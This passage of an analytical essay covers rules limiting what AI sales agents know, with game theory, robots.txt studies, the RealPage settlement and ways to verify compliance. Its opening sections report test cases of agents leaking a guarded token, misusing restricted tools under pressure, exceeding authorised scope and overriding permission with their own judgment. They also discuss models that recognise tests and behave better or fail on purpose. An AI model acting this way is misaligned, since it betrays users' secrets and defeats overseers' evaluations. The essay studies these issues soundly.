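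One response is to divide the work between agents, so that the one handling complaints sees the buyer's history and the one setting prices doesn't. This turns a "do not use" rule into an access limit, but only if the first agent keeps the history from the second. *Got a Secret?* (2026) found that agents who see others disclosing private facts become more likely to treat such facts as shareable. In a test by the company AE Studio, coding agents had to repair a pricing service while guarding a token, a kind of digital key. According to TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts*, agents gave the token away in 15 percent of 181 trials when a forum of other agents offered help in return, compared with 2 percent on ordinary forums. They rarely told their users about this unprompted, but unlike the simulated traders, all of them admitted it when asked.

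### How far the rates depend on the test

In these experiments, models broke their rules anywhere from almost never to almost always, and the scenario explains much of the difference. The Check Point agent obeyed its rule in 91 percent of runs under one condition and broke it in 98 percent under another. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Cheat When Operational Pressure Mounts, Research Shows* describes a similar effect in PropensityBench, a test by Scale AI and academic partners that gives models both permitted and restricted tools. On average, models misused the restricted tools 18.6 percent of the time under low pressure, and more than twice as often when they had less time or fewer steps.

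Tasks that an agent can't complete within the rules are a particular problem, and test designers often choose them because they produce breaches to study. Such tests may provide little evidence about a seller who can always make a sale at 60 without opening any file. In 2026 agents at OpenAI exceeded their authorised scope during both tests and training, and Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that some of the tasks in one of those tests were impossible. But some agents tested by the UK's AI Security Institute went beyond their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended, according to Scientific American, although some of the institute's prompts were faulty.

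Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* quotes OpenAI's more general lesson from one of its own cases, that a model can "substitute its own judgment about likely harm" for the permission it needs. Information rules are especially vulnerable to this because reading a file seldom seems to hurt anyone. The AI seller could decide that looking at the buyer's history is harmless as long as it keeps the price reasonable.

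Models also differ a great deal in how much they leak. In the AE Studio test, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request from the forum in all 50 of its trials, while cheaper models such as DeepSeek V4 Flash accounted for much of the leaking. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, gives examples of agents leaking private details, including on two tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 completed without leaking. These examples don't establish how often each model leaks, but they show that an agent could do the work without leaking. Owners can therefore reduce breaches considerably by choosing their model carefully.

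### What a low rate can show

Fifty trials without a breach are encouraging, but they don't rule out a breach rate that would matter in a large business. A model with a true breach rate of 5.8 percent would still get through 50 independent trials without a breach one time in twenty, yet it would commit about 58 breaches in 1,000 sales.

More trials would narrow this range if the model behaved in tests as it does at work. Some models may not. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes told testers that it thought they were testing it. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, whether or not anything like a plan lies behind the difference. Suppose it recognises a test with probability *r* and then never breaks the rule, but otherwise breaks it at rate *b*. The measured rate is

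*m* = (1 − *r*) × *b*.

If the model recognises nine tests in ten, a measured rate of 1 percent means a real rate of 10 percent. If it recognises every test, the measured rate is zero whatever it does in real use. Running more trials can't correct this, because the developer doesn't know *r*, the share of tests the model recognises. Counting the tests it mentions in its reasoning gives only a minimum estimate of *r*, because it could recognise a test without mentioning it.

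Recognising a test can also raise the measured rate. If a model treats a simulated trading firm as fiction, it may use the tip because the character it plays would, and Shkolnikov's objection suggests that some do. Suppose a model recognises half of its tests and uses the tip in 60 percent of those, but in only 10 percent of those it takes to be real. The measured rate would be 35 percent, about what Onyame and colleagues found for single agents, and would greatly overstate the danger. Neither a high rate nor a low one directly predicts the rate in real work, although a high one does show that the model is able to break the rule.

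Developers can make tests more realistic or check records of real work, which narrows the gap between how an AI behaves in tests and in real use but may not close it. Access limits avoid some of the problem, because an owner can establish that a file was never on the AI's computer without relying on how the AI behaves. If the file is there but locked, testing the lock by telling the AI to get past it is less reliable, because an AI that recognises the test may fail on purpose.

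## Why would an owner break the rule?

A parity rule may come from a legislature, an industry body or the owner himself, but it reaches the buyer through the owner, who applies it by setting the limits his AI works within. A perfectly obedient AI never opens a file that its owner has told it to leave alone, but it will open the file if he later tells it to. The more reliably an AI follows instructions, the more the rule depends on the person giving them.

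In the sale, the owner earns an extra 20 per deal on average by telling the AI to open the file, and the buyer sees only a price. The owner doesn't even have to show the AI the file. If another program reads it and tells the AI what to charge, the AI learns only the price and would pass any test of its own knowledge. To protect the buyer, the rule would have to cover everything that goes into the price.

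The owner is often a company, and the people in it may want different things. A sales manager on commission gains from the file even if the directors meant to keep the promise. Anthropic's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), addresses a far more serious version of this problem. For AI that could do the work of large research teams, it recommends controls that stop employees, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around internal rules on use. Anthropic recommends these controls for the whole industry but does not commit to adopting them on its own.

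### Two sellers and one rule

Competition makes breaking the rule more tempting. Imagine two sellers, A and B, who have both promised to keep their AIs ignorant. A seller who secretly breaks the promise can tailor his prices and take customers from the other. The profits below, for one round of business, are invented for illustration, with A's first:

| | B keeps the rule | B breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
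| A keeps the rule | 60, 60 | 35, 80 |
| A breaks the rule | 80, 35 | 50, 50 |

If B keeps the rule, A earns 80 by breaking it and 60 by keeping it. If B breaks it, A earns 50 by breaking it too and 35 by keeping it. So A does better by breaking the rule whatever B does, and the same is true of B. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both owners break the rule and earn 50 each, even if they would prefer a market in which everyone kept it and they earned 60 each.

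If the sellers meet repeatedly, each can keep the rule until one of them breaks it, then abandon it for good. A seller who breaks the rule gains 20 in that round but loses 10 in every later round, because he earns 50 instead of 60. Keeping the rule pays if he expects at least two more rounds on average.

That calculation assumes that each seller immediately learns what the other has done. If a breach is discovered with probability *p* in each round, keeping the rule pays only if a seller expects at least 2/*p* more rounds, or 20 rounds when *p* is 0.1. The honest seller will notice her profit fall from 60 to 35, but a fall in demand would look much the same.

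Buyers may not want the sellers to succeed in limiting what they know. If both sellers know how much each buyer would pay and undercut each other for each customer, buyers may receive some of the profit that the sellers lose. An agreement between competitors to know less could then be a way to keep prices high.

### Tying the AI's hands where others can see

An owner can also gain by restricting his own AI. According to *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, the idea that a player can do better by committing himself goes back to Schelling's work of 1956 and 1960. One way to commit is to hand the game to an agent with irreversible instructions. In the 1980s the economists John Vickers, Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd applied this approach, known as strategic delegation, to companies, whose owners can choose how to reward the managers who compete for them.

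For example, two firms each decide how many machines to make, at no cost, and the price of a machine is 12 minus the total number made. When each firm's choice is a best response to the other's, each makes 4, the price is 4 and each earns 16. If one owner irrevocably orders his AI to make 6 and the rival firm sees the order, the rival's best response is to make 3. The price is then 3, so the owner earns 18 and the rival earns 9. If both owners try something similar, by rewarding their agents for every machine sold as well as for profit, each firm makes 4.8 and earns about 11.5, less than the 16 each would have earned if both had left their agents alone.

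The first owner gains only because the rival sees the order. If he gives it in secret, the rival goes on making 4, the price falls to 2 and he earns 12 instead of 16. He therefore has no reason to give the order, and the rival has no reason to believe him if he claims to have given it. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argues that contracts nobody else can see fail as commitments when everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems between owner and agent, and that the two have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz adds that these conditions typically don't hold, and that terms written only to manage the agent may then also commit him credibly in his dealings with others.

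A human salesman may be lazy, or too embarrassed to overcharge, and his employer's contract has to allow for this. An AI that wants only what its owner wants is closer to the case in which a hidden contract commits nobody. According to *Commitments with Third Parties*, even a visible and irrevocable contract also helps the owner only if he can cut off further communication with his agent, or cut the agent off from the opponent. Otherwise all three can bargain again, and the owner never does better than he could have done alone. Most owners can send their AI a new instruction within seconds.

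The same reasoning applies when an owner promises that the AI won't know something about a buyer. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be worth 60 or 100 to her. She must spend 5 to visit the shop before she finds out which, and the AI could learn it from her file. If she can see that the AI has no file, she expects a price of 60, so she visits and ends up 15 ahead on average, and the owner earns 60. If she can't see this, she expects the owner to open the file once she is in the shop, because doing so earns 80 on average instead of 60. She would then pay the machine's full value and lose the 5 she spent on the visit, so she stays at home and neither of them gets anything.

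The owner in this example would be better off without the file, but only if buyers could tell that he didn't have it. That gives him a reason to invite inspection. Katz's exception suggests that an owner can sometimes be believed without inspection. If a shop keeps no customer records because it is afraid of a leak, customers can believe it has none without looking at its computers, because they understand why the shop would choose this.

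### Losses that people don't notice

The buyer who stays at home has worked out what the owner will do, but real customers may not suspect anything. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market the company ran for 69 of its employees in December 2025. Its AI model Claude briefly interviewed each of them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each had $100 to spend. AI agents then did all the bargaining, and nobody had to approve a deal. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting an agent that ran on the company's smallest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead.

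Compared with Haiku, Opus earned a seller $2.68 more and saved a buyer $2.45 on the same item, when the average price was about $20. A broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and for $38 when Haiku was. How people told their agents to bargain mattered much less. Items from sellers who had asked for aggressive tactics sold for more, but mainly because those sellers had also asked for higher prices.

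Participants then rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what they bought and sold with Opus and 11 preferred what they bought and sold with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance.

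The stronger agents won by bargaining better, not by knowing more, so nobody in the experiment broke a parity rule. But the people who lost, like the buyer in the sale, saw prices that looked reasonable. They could also compare the results of all four markets, which an ordinary shopper can't do. Their losses were about an eighth of the average price, whereas the buyer in the sale can pay 100 instead of 60, and a gap that large might be easier to notice. The experiment was also small, with volunteers from one company, and Anthropic acknowledges that its estimates may be too high if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities.

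### A voluntary limit on what AI may collect

Since 1994, website operators have used a file called robots.txt to list the pages that automated visitors may read. The file doesn't block anyone and isn't legally binding, so this restriction on information works only if the visitor's owner chooses to respect it.

*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) reports on nine AI crawlers, programs that visit and copy web pages, that visited the researchers' sites uninvited over six months. Seven of them, including crawlers from Amazon, Apple and OpenAI, obeyed the sites' robots.txt files. ByteDance's crawler read the file but did not obey it. The researchers also tested 23 third-party crawlers, and 20 never fetched the file.

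Compliance seems to fall as owners have to give up more to follow the rule. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) tested three versions of the file on a busy university site for two weeks each. The first version set a 30-second wait between pages, and average compliance was 62 percent. The second allowed most visitors into only one part of the site, and compliance fell to 31 percent. The third barred them from the whole site, and it fell to 26 percent. The 62 percent figure overstates the rule's effect, because many bots already waited that long before it was introduced.

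An owner's promise did not reliably predict whether its crawler would obey the file. OpenAI's and Anthropic's training crawlers obeyed the total ban completely. Apple and the marketing company BrightEdge had also promised to respect the file, but their crawlers scored 4 percent and zero for compliance. Some scores may be unfair to the owner, since Kim and colleagues found signs that some visitors were using other bots' names.

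An owner can also narrow a promise instead of breaking it. When a person asks ChatGPT about a web page, a program called ChatGPT-User may fetch it. In 2025 Kim and colleagues listed this program among those whose owners promised to respect robots.txt, and it obeyed the total ban they tested. OpenAI has since removed it from the promise, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. OpenAI now says that because a user starts these visits, "robots.txt rules may not apply". Search Engine Journal reports that Perplexity takes the same view of its own page fetcher, while Anthropic says that all its bots respect the file.

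*Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) found that behaviour matched these statements. Anthropic's page fetcher had requested robots.txt within the hour before 99.9 percent of its page requests. OpenAI's fetcher never requested it in the tests and, as far as the researchers could tell, neither did the fetcher from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Because the test sites allowed everyone in, the results show which fetchers check the rule but can't show which would break it.

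OpenAI's reason has some force, because a person's own web browser doesn't check robots.txt either. But Chen and colleagues also found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI keep the pages they fetch and use them to answer other people's questions. A visit made for one user can therefore provide information to many other users, much as a crawler's visit does.

A commercial estimate suggests that breaches of explicit bans are also common. PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026) reports that about 15 percent of the AI page fetchers identified in the first half of 2026 reached pages on European sites that had banned them. TollBit sells content licensing and bot monitoring, so it has an interest in high figures. Website owners are still better placed than the buyer in the sale to detect a breach, because they can record every visit and check for banned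 visitors, while she has no record of what the AI read before it quoted her a price.

### Promises that laboratories changed

AI companies have also changed safety promises. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its scaling policy, which committed it to pause developing and deploying its models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic argues in the policy that if one developer pauses while the others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", which resembles the argument facing the two sellers. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

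The old promise was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, point to a footnote that would have let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors weren't meeting similar standards. They add that Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic itself gave this problem as a reason for the change. A parity rule has the same weakness if the owner decides what counts as a breach.

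Williams and Freund think the new policy is more honest, and they note that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added regular public risk reports. But they also expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. The policy now includes some commitments that apply only when Anthropic can be confident that other developers are doing the same. This is like the seller who keeps the rule as long as his competitor does, and it has the same drawback that each company must be able to see what the others do.

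At present, AI companies often can't tell what safeguards their competitors have. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the US government. The average score was 53 percent, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 83 percent. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero. The scores count only what companies had published by the end of 2024, so a company that scored zero may protect its models well, but its competitors can't respond to safeguards they don't know about.

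What developers know about each other's capabilities also affects how much they risk. In a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, each developer in a race has a capability *x* and gives up an amount *s* of it for safety. The one with the highest *x* − *s* wins, and the winning AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A developer with a capability of 0.9 can give up nearly 0.4 for safety and still beat a rival with 0.5 that gives up nothing. Against a rival with 0.85, it can give up less than 0.05. A developer can therefore be more cautious if it learns that its rival is far behind than if it learns that the rival is close. In that model, public knowledge of everyone's capabilities often makes the race more dangerous.

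Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in the preliminary draft *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, find that public knowledge of where developers stand makes a race more dangerous when a tiny lead guarantees victory. When luck plays a larger part, a developer gains less by cutting safety, and most developers who know where they stand spend more on safety, except those who are close together. Public knowledge is then often safer.

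### What holds owners back

Some owners keep such rules even though they could profit by breaking them. One reason is reputation, which can deter breaches even if few come to light. Suppose the owner whose buyers must pay for a visit earns 60 per sale by keeping the rule or 80 by breaking it while they trust him, and nothing once they learn of a breach. If there is a 90 percent chance of another sale after each one, he does better by keeping the rule as long as each breach has at least a 1 in 27 chance of being discovered. But this requires buyers to find out and then stay away. If they see only prices that look reasonable, as in Project Deal, the chance of discovery may be far below 1 in 27.

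Liability increases the penalty for owners who are caught breaking the rule, but not their chance of being caught. It also gives them a reason to collect less data, since they may have to answer for every record they hold.

Customers with some bargaining power can demand restraint. A hospital choosing between AI suppliers can write limits on the use of its data into the contract and switch if its supplier breaks them. Someone buying a single machine has no lawyer to negotiate terms and no future orders to withhold. The websites in the robots.txt studies have even less influence because they aren't the AI companies' customers.

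An owner who is afraid of his own AI has the best reason to keep the rule. He may worry that it will leak what it knows or use that knowledge against him, so the rule protects him as well as the buyer. Let *r* be the loss he expects to suffer if his AI has the buyers' files. In the game with two sellers, breaking the rule earns him 80 − *r* if his competitor keeps it and 50 − *r* if she breaks it. If *r* is above 20, he keeps the rule whatever she does. If *r* is below 15 for both sellers, both break it as before. If *r* is between 15 and 20 for both, each does better by doing the opposite of the other, so one breaks the rule while the other keeps it.

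In this calculation, the owner counts only his own losses. If an AI with too much information could cause a disaster with total losses of 1,000, and the owner would bear 100 of that, he counts only the 100. Emery and colleagues find a related problem in races between developers. When everyone's safety depends on the losing developers' precautions as well as the winner's, the race becomes more dangerous, partly because each developer relies on the others to be careful.

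## Can an outsider check that the rule is kept?

The sum that applied to penalties in an AI's training also applies to an owner who gains 20 per sale by opening the buyer's file. If a regulator catches a breach with probability *p*, the owner gains nothing on average by breaking the rule as long as the penalty *F* is large enough:

*F* ≥ 20/*p*.

If one breach in ten ends in payment, the payment must again be at least 200 to deter the owner. US antitrust law lets people sue for three times their losses. The buyer loses the 20 that the owner gains, so a similar rule would let her claim 60. That would deter him only if at least one breach in three ended in payment.

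Mistaken accusations raise the minimum penalty. If the regulator punishes an innocent owner with probability *f*, the penalty must be at least 20/(*p* − *f*). With *p* at 0.1 and *f* at 0.05, the minimum is 400, and an honest owner loses an average of 20 per sale to false accusations. If a check is as likely to accuse an honest owner as a guilty one, no penalty is large enough.

Good records lower the penalty needed. Suppose the owner opens the file in 50 sales, each with a separate 10 percent chance of discovery. The regulator then has a 99.5 percent chance of catching him at least once. If one discovery leads the regulator back through all 50 sales, a total penalty of about 1,005 cancels his gain of 1,000, which is about 20 per sale instead of 200. But this assumes that the checks miss breaches at random. If the file goes through a program that nobody checks, the regulator will miss all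 50.

### Proving that an AI did not use something

A single log entry, email or honest employee can prove that an AI used the buyer's file, but to prove that it didn't, the owner has to account for every copy of the file and every program that influenced the price.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, describe the same difficulty between countries. They ask how the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. If it promised to build only AI that can't or won't help with such threats, a rival would have to believe that the promise holds for every capable system it knows about and that no others exist. Similarly, the buyer would have to believe that the selling AI didn't read her file and that no other program read it and gave the selling AI a price.

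Inference makes the owner's denial even harder to check. Suppose ten buyers who value the machine at 100 are each quoted 100. This doesn't prove that the AI read their files, because an AI that guesses correctly 80 percent of the time from buyers' messages would do the same in 11 percent of cases (0.8 to the tenth power). A dishonest owner can also hide his cheating by letting the AI read every file and telling it to quote the wrong price to one buyer in five, chosen at random. Comparing prices with buyers' true values would then give the same result as for an honest AI that guesses with 80 percent accuracy. If his AI can't guess, he earns 70 per sale this way instead of 60.

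A rule that only bars the AI from receiving the buyer's file is therefore easier to check than one that bars it from knowing her value, but it protects her less.

### What each kind of check can show

The simplest evidence is a log of everything the AI received. Each entry can contain a short code calculated from the entry before it, so that changing an old entry invalidates every code after it. If the owner gives an outsider the latest code each day, the outsider can tell if the owner later rewrites the log. Web browsers already rely on public logs of this type to expose improperly issued security certificates. However, the owner could leave something out of the log from the start, and the outsider couldn't tell from the log that it was missing.

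An independent auditor can look for information missing from the log by reading code, searching databases and questioning staff. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that a rigorous audit requires access to a model's inner workings and to information about how its developer built it, not just the ability to question it. Outside testing of leading models in 2025 and 2026 has mostly concerned dangerous abilities and behaviour, not whether a model kept to a limit on its information. An audit also describes the system only as it was when the auditors visited, and the owner can change it afterwards.

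An auditor can also send the AI the same messages twice, once with a forbidden file that gives the buyer's value as 60 and once with one that gives it as 100. An AI that only guesses from the messages has the same evidence both times, so this test can separate guessing from reading, which a comparison of ordinary sales can't do. If the AI otherwise always quotes 60 and reads the file in one sale out of ten, 29 pairs of runs give a 95 percent chance of catching it at least once. Language models often give different answers to the same message, so a real test would need more pairs. The test could also fail if the AI recognises it or the owner recognises the auditor.

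Outsiders without access to the files have to rely on prices. In December 2025 Consumer Reports and the campaign group Groundwork Collaborative reported that volunteers shopping for the same groceries through the delivery company Instacart saw prices that differed by as much as 23 percent for some items. Instacart replied that it was running price tests and did not use personal data to set prices. Outsiders could tell from the volunteers' prices that customers paid different amounts, but not why.

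Hardware attestation goes further than a log because a computer chip identifies the program it has loaded. The chip calculates a code from the software and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. An outsider can then compare the code with that of a program she has inspected. Apple has used this method for some of its AI features since 2024, and a customer's device sends requests only to servers whose attested software Apple has published. Nvidia's current AI chips also support attestation. But in October 2025 researchers reported that someone with physical access to a server could forge attestation reports on recent Intel processors, and the owner of an AI often has that access. Attestation also covers only the program. If the program takes a recommended price from another computer, the report can be valid even if that computer has read the buyer's file.

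More ambitious hardware would enforce limits on how developers use the chips. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that this technology could still take "several years" to develop. They add that a system without the forbidden abilities might still contribute to research that leads to those abilities.

Proofs about training data address what a model learned before anyone used it. In 2023 Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed that a developer give a verifier its training data, its code and copies of the model saved at several stages. The verifier repeats some of the stages and checks whether she gets the same model. If she repeats one stage in ten and the developer hid the forbidden documents in a single stage, she has a one-in-ten chance of repeating that stage, so the penalty formula applies again. Even a complete check shows only which documents the developer used, not whether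 anyone could infer the forbidden fact from them.

The developer also has to let the verifier see the data, unless it uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its inputs. In 2024 Kasra Abbaszadeh and three colleagues produced such proofs for training an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each training step took about 15 minutes to prove. Training runs have many thousands of steps, and leading language models are thousands of times larger than this network.

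Proving that a model trained on something is much easier than proving that it didn't. A website owner can choose one of 1,000 equally plausible codes at random and hide it in a page. If a model later rates that code the most likely of the 1,000, the owner knows that a model that had never seen the code would have had only a one in 1,000 chance of doing so. If the model doesn't, she has learned little, because models often retain nothing of a text they have seen once.

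### The rent-setting case

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US government and several states sued it in August 2024, and the Justice Department's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025) reprints their amended complaint. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private records, including the rents tenants paid after discounts, the status of leases, and the number of people who had visited or applied. They also alleged that RealPage updated these records every night, combined them, and used them to recommend rents to the same landlords. By its own estimate, RealPage controlled at least 80 percent of the market for such software. According to the complaint, it told one landlord that competitors' data could show when to raise a rent by $50 instead of $10.

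RealPage settled with the federal government in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) says that when the software recommends a rent, it may generally use only the landlord's own private data and public data. This is close to the fairness version of the parity rule, with the landlord as the relevant human. The *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) treats asking prices, discounts and vacancies as public if a landlord would reveal them to "any natural person who reasonably presents himself as a prospective renter". So the software may use what a landlord could learn by phoning a competitor and asking about a flat.

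The rule has two exceptions. If a building has less than two years of its own records and its owner has no comparable building, the software may borrow records from another owner's building in a different metropolitan area. It may also make limited use of surveys RealPage carried out before the end of September 2024.

The limits on training are looser. RealPage may train its models on competing landlords' private records if these are at least 12 months old and don't come from leases still in force. It may use competitors' rents to train only the model that predicts whether a tenant will renew after receiving an offer. Its three current models may distinguish between states but not between cities, and new models trained on private data may not distinguish even between states. RealPage had to retrain any model that didn't comply. The age limit keeps a competitor's current rent out of the model,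 but the model may still learn from thousands of buildings how tenants respond to rent increases. No single landlord could learn that from their own records, so the settlement does not impose parity on training.

The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a non-profit that promotes competition, criticised the settlement before the court approved it. It objected, among other things, that RealPage may continue to collect most of the private data and is restricted only in how it uses them. Outsiders therefore have a "do not use" rule to check.

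The institute also objects that landlords may enter private information they have obtained about their competitors, and that RealPage could use it both in training and in recommending rents. But the judgment bars the use of such entries in training, and bars RealPage from giving one landlord's entries to another through the software. Its text does seem to let the software use a landlord's entries when recommending rents for his own buildings, which is hard to reconcile with the government's explanation that recommendations rest only on his own private data and public data.

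The institute's broadest objection would remain even if RealPage used no private data. The company could recommend a 20 percent rent increase to every landlord in a city, and each could safely raise rents by 10 percent, knowing that competitors had probably received similar advice. This resembles the pricing programs that kept prices high using only public information. The settlement does restrict some of the software's features. For example, RealPage may not discourage landlords from rejecting a recommendation. *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (Perlman, 2026) reports that the government told the court in May 2026 that the settlement fully resolved the problem.

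### Who checks RealPage

The government chooses a monitor, subject to the court's approval, and RealPage pays the monitor. The monitor can inspect the software's code, interview employees, and obtain documents that show how RealPage trains its models, how the models set prices, and whether they use private data. Employees may speak to the monitor without reprisal. Every year, RealPage's chief lawyer must certify, under penalty of perjury, that the company has kept to the limits on data.

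These powers allow a thorough audit, and they make a breach risky for individuals as well as for the company. The judgment does not require tests with and without competitors' data, though the monitor may be able to ask for them. If the government accuses RealPage of a breach, it has to show only that the breach more likely than not occurred. US courts usually demand stronger evidence before holding someone in contempt, so the lower standard raises the chance that a real breach is punished.

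The monitor serves for three years, and the government can extend that term by up to 18 months. The judgment lasts for seven years unless the government ends it after four. RealPage's own compliance officer must audit certain software features and the borrowed records, but the judgment doesn't list the main ban on competitors' data among the things the officer must audit. Once the monitor leaves, outsiders will depend on the lawyer's certificate and on any inspections the government chooses to make. Tenants will learn little even while the monitor serves, because the government and the monitor must keep the monitor's reports confidential, except in legal proceedings or where the law requires disclosure.

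A judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). Other cases continued. A group of states asked the court to reject RealPage's argument that the federal settlement had ended their claims, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. The government has also sought separate judgments against landlords. The definitions in the judgment it proposed for the landlord Willow Bridge in July 2026 specify that information doesn't become private merely because a third party sells it by subscription (Justice Department, 2026). A landlord bound by that judgment may therefore be able to use data that no tenant would buy.

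RealPage told prospective clients that its two main products let landlords outperform their competitors by 2 to 7 percent, according to the complaint. Suppose all of this was extra rent that came from the shared data, and that regulators catch one such scheme in ten. To deter such schemes, the penalty would have to be 20 to 70 percent of the rent collected. The federal settlement contained no financial penalty for RealPage, according to Real Estate News' *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit* (2025), but landlords have paid. WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active* reports that Greystar, one of the largest, paid several states $7 million. In October 2026 a judge gave final approval to settlements worth about $360 million between renters and dozens of corporate landlords (Monterose, 2026, *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage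 Class Deals*). Nobody has established how much the landlords gained, so it is unclear whether these sums would deter others.

### State laws on pricing algorithms

New York and California have set different limits by law. Under a New York law that took effect in December 2025, landlords may not use software to coordinate rents by collecting prices or lease dates from several landlords and turning them into recommendations. The ban explicitly covers training an algorithm on such data and doesn't distinguish public from private data, so an inspector need not trace where each figure came from. RealPage sued in November 2025, arguing that a ban covering public data violates its freedom of speech. California's law, in force since January 2026, applies to every industry. It bars businesses from using a shared pricing algorithm that draws on competitors' data as part of an agreement to restrain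 trade, and from coercing others to adopt the prices it recommends.

Neither law would help the buyer in the sale, because her seller uses data about her, not about his competitors. A second New York law, in force since November 2025, is closer to her case. It requires many sellers who set prices with a customer's personal data to display the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data", though it doesn't forbid them to use the data. A buyer who sees no notice may conclude that the seller hasn't opened her file. But a seller who breaks the law also displays no notice, so she can rely on its absence only as far as the state is able to catch such sellers.

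### When silence gives an owner away

Voluntary proof works the other way round, because honest sellers are the ones with something to show. In the earlier example, the buyer must spend 5 to visit a shop, where she gains 20 on average if the seller has no file on her and nothing if he has one. If a share *h* of the sellers who offer no proof are honest, visiting one of them is worth 20*h* − 5 to her on average, so she goes if *h* is above one quarter.

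Now suppose sellers can cheaply prove that they have no file. A visit to a seller with proof is worth 15, which is more than a visit to a silent seller as long as some silent sellers are dishonest. She therefore prefers sellers with proof, which gives honest sellers a reason to provide it. As they do, *h* falls towards zero, and eventually nobody visits a silent seller. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed this argument in 1981 for sellers who know the quality of their goods. Where proof is cheap, a regulator may not need to demand it.

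If proof is impossible, every seller makes the same promise. While *h* is above one quarter, buyers visit every seller, and a dishonest seller earns 80 per sale while an honest one earns 60. Sellers who notice this have a reason to start opening files. Once *h* falls below one quarter, buyers stop visiting, and the remaining honest sellers lose their customers too.

When proof is possible but expensive, large sellers can afford it more easily than small ones. Suppose an audit costs 30,000. A seller with 10,000 sales pays 3 per sale, while one with 100 sales would have to pay 300, more than the 60 he earns on each. The small seller therefore skips the audit even if he is honest, and buyers can't tell him from a cheat.

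The argument also holds only if buyers take silence as a sign of bad news. In laboratory experiments by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, players with bad news often kept quiet, and their counterparts were not suspicious enough of the silence. A shopper who has never heard of an audit for pricing software won't notice that a shop lacks one.

### Audit laws and voluntary accords

Recent laws on advanced AI could lead developers to provide some proof routinely, but they mostly concern other risks. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and use outside assessors. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Neither law limits what a model may know. In September 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes internal controls and an external auditor,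 according to the Associated Press, but reports of its terms mention no such limit.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and California has required something similar for generative AI since January 2026. These summaries are too general to show that a particular fact was absent. European data-protection law comes closest to a parity rule for the buyer's file, because a company that collected personal data for one purpose generally may not reuse it for an incompatible one. A regulator can demand the company's records, but still has to establish what the AI did with the data.

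### Promises between countries

Governments face the honest seller's problem when they promise not to misuse AI. Patell and Guest worry that if a country seems close to having an AI that would give it overwhelming power, its rivals might attack first. The country would then want to convince them that it won't use that power to threaten their survival.

Giving something up at the start doesn't prove good intentions. In the shop example, an honest seller earns 60 from a visit and a dishonest one earns 80, so the dishonest seller will spend at least as much to attract the buyer. Patell and Guest argue that an aggressive country likewise gains more from avoiding an early attack, so it can match any sacrifice a peaceful one would make. They consider a deposit more promising, because the country would get it back only if it kept its promise. An owner could also offer a deposit, which would have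 to be at least 20/*p* by the penalty formula.

A country's deposit might have to be impossibly large, because overwhelming power could be worth more than anything the country could stake. Its government may also change, or its aims may change as its power grows. The strongest reassurance would be AI that refuses to help with such plans even when its own government asks. Patell and Guest note that developers can't yet make AI refuse reliably, and that the refusal would also have to carry over to any later system the AI helps build.

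They think partial reassurance could still be enough. Rivals don't know whether such power is possible, whether the other country will get it, or whether it would use it against them. A promise they only half believe may persuade them not to attack, just as the buyer will visit a shop she thinks will probably cheat her, as long as she puts the chance that it is honest above one quarter.

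## When is it right to plan for an AI as an adversary?

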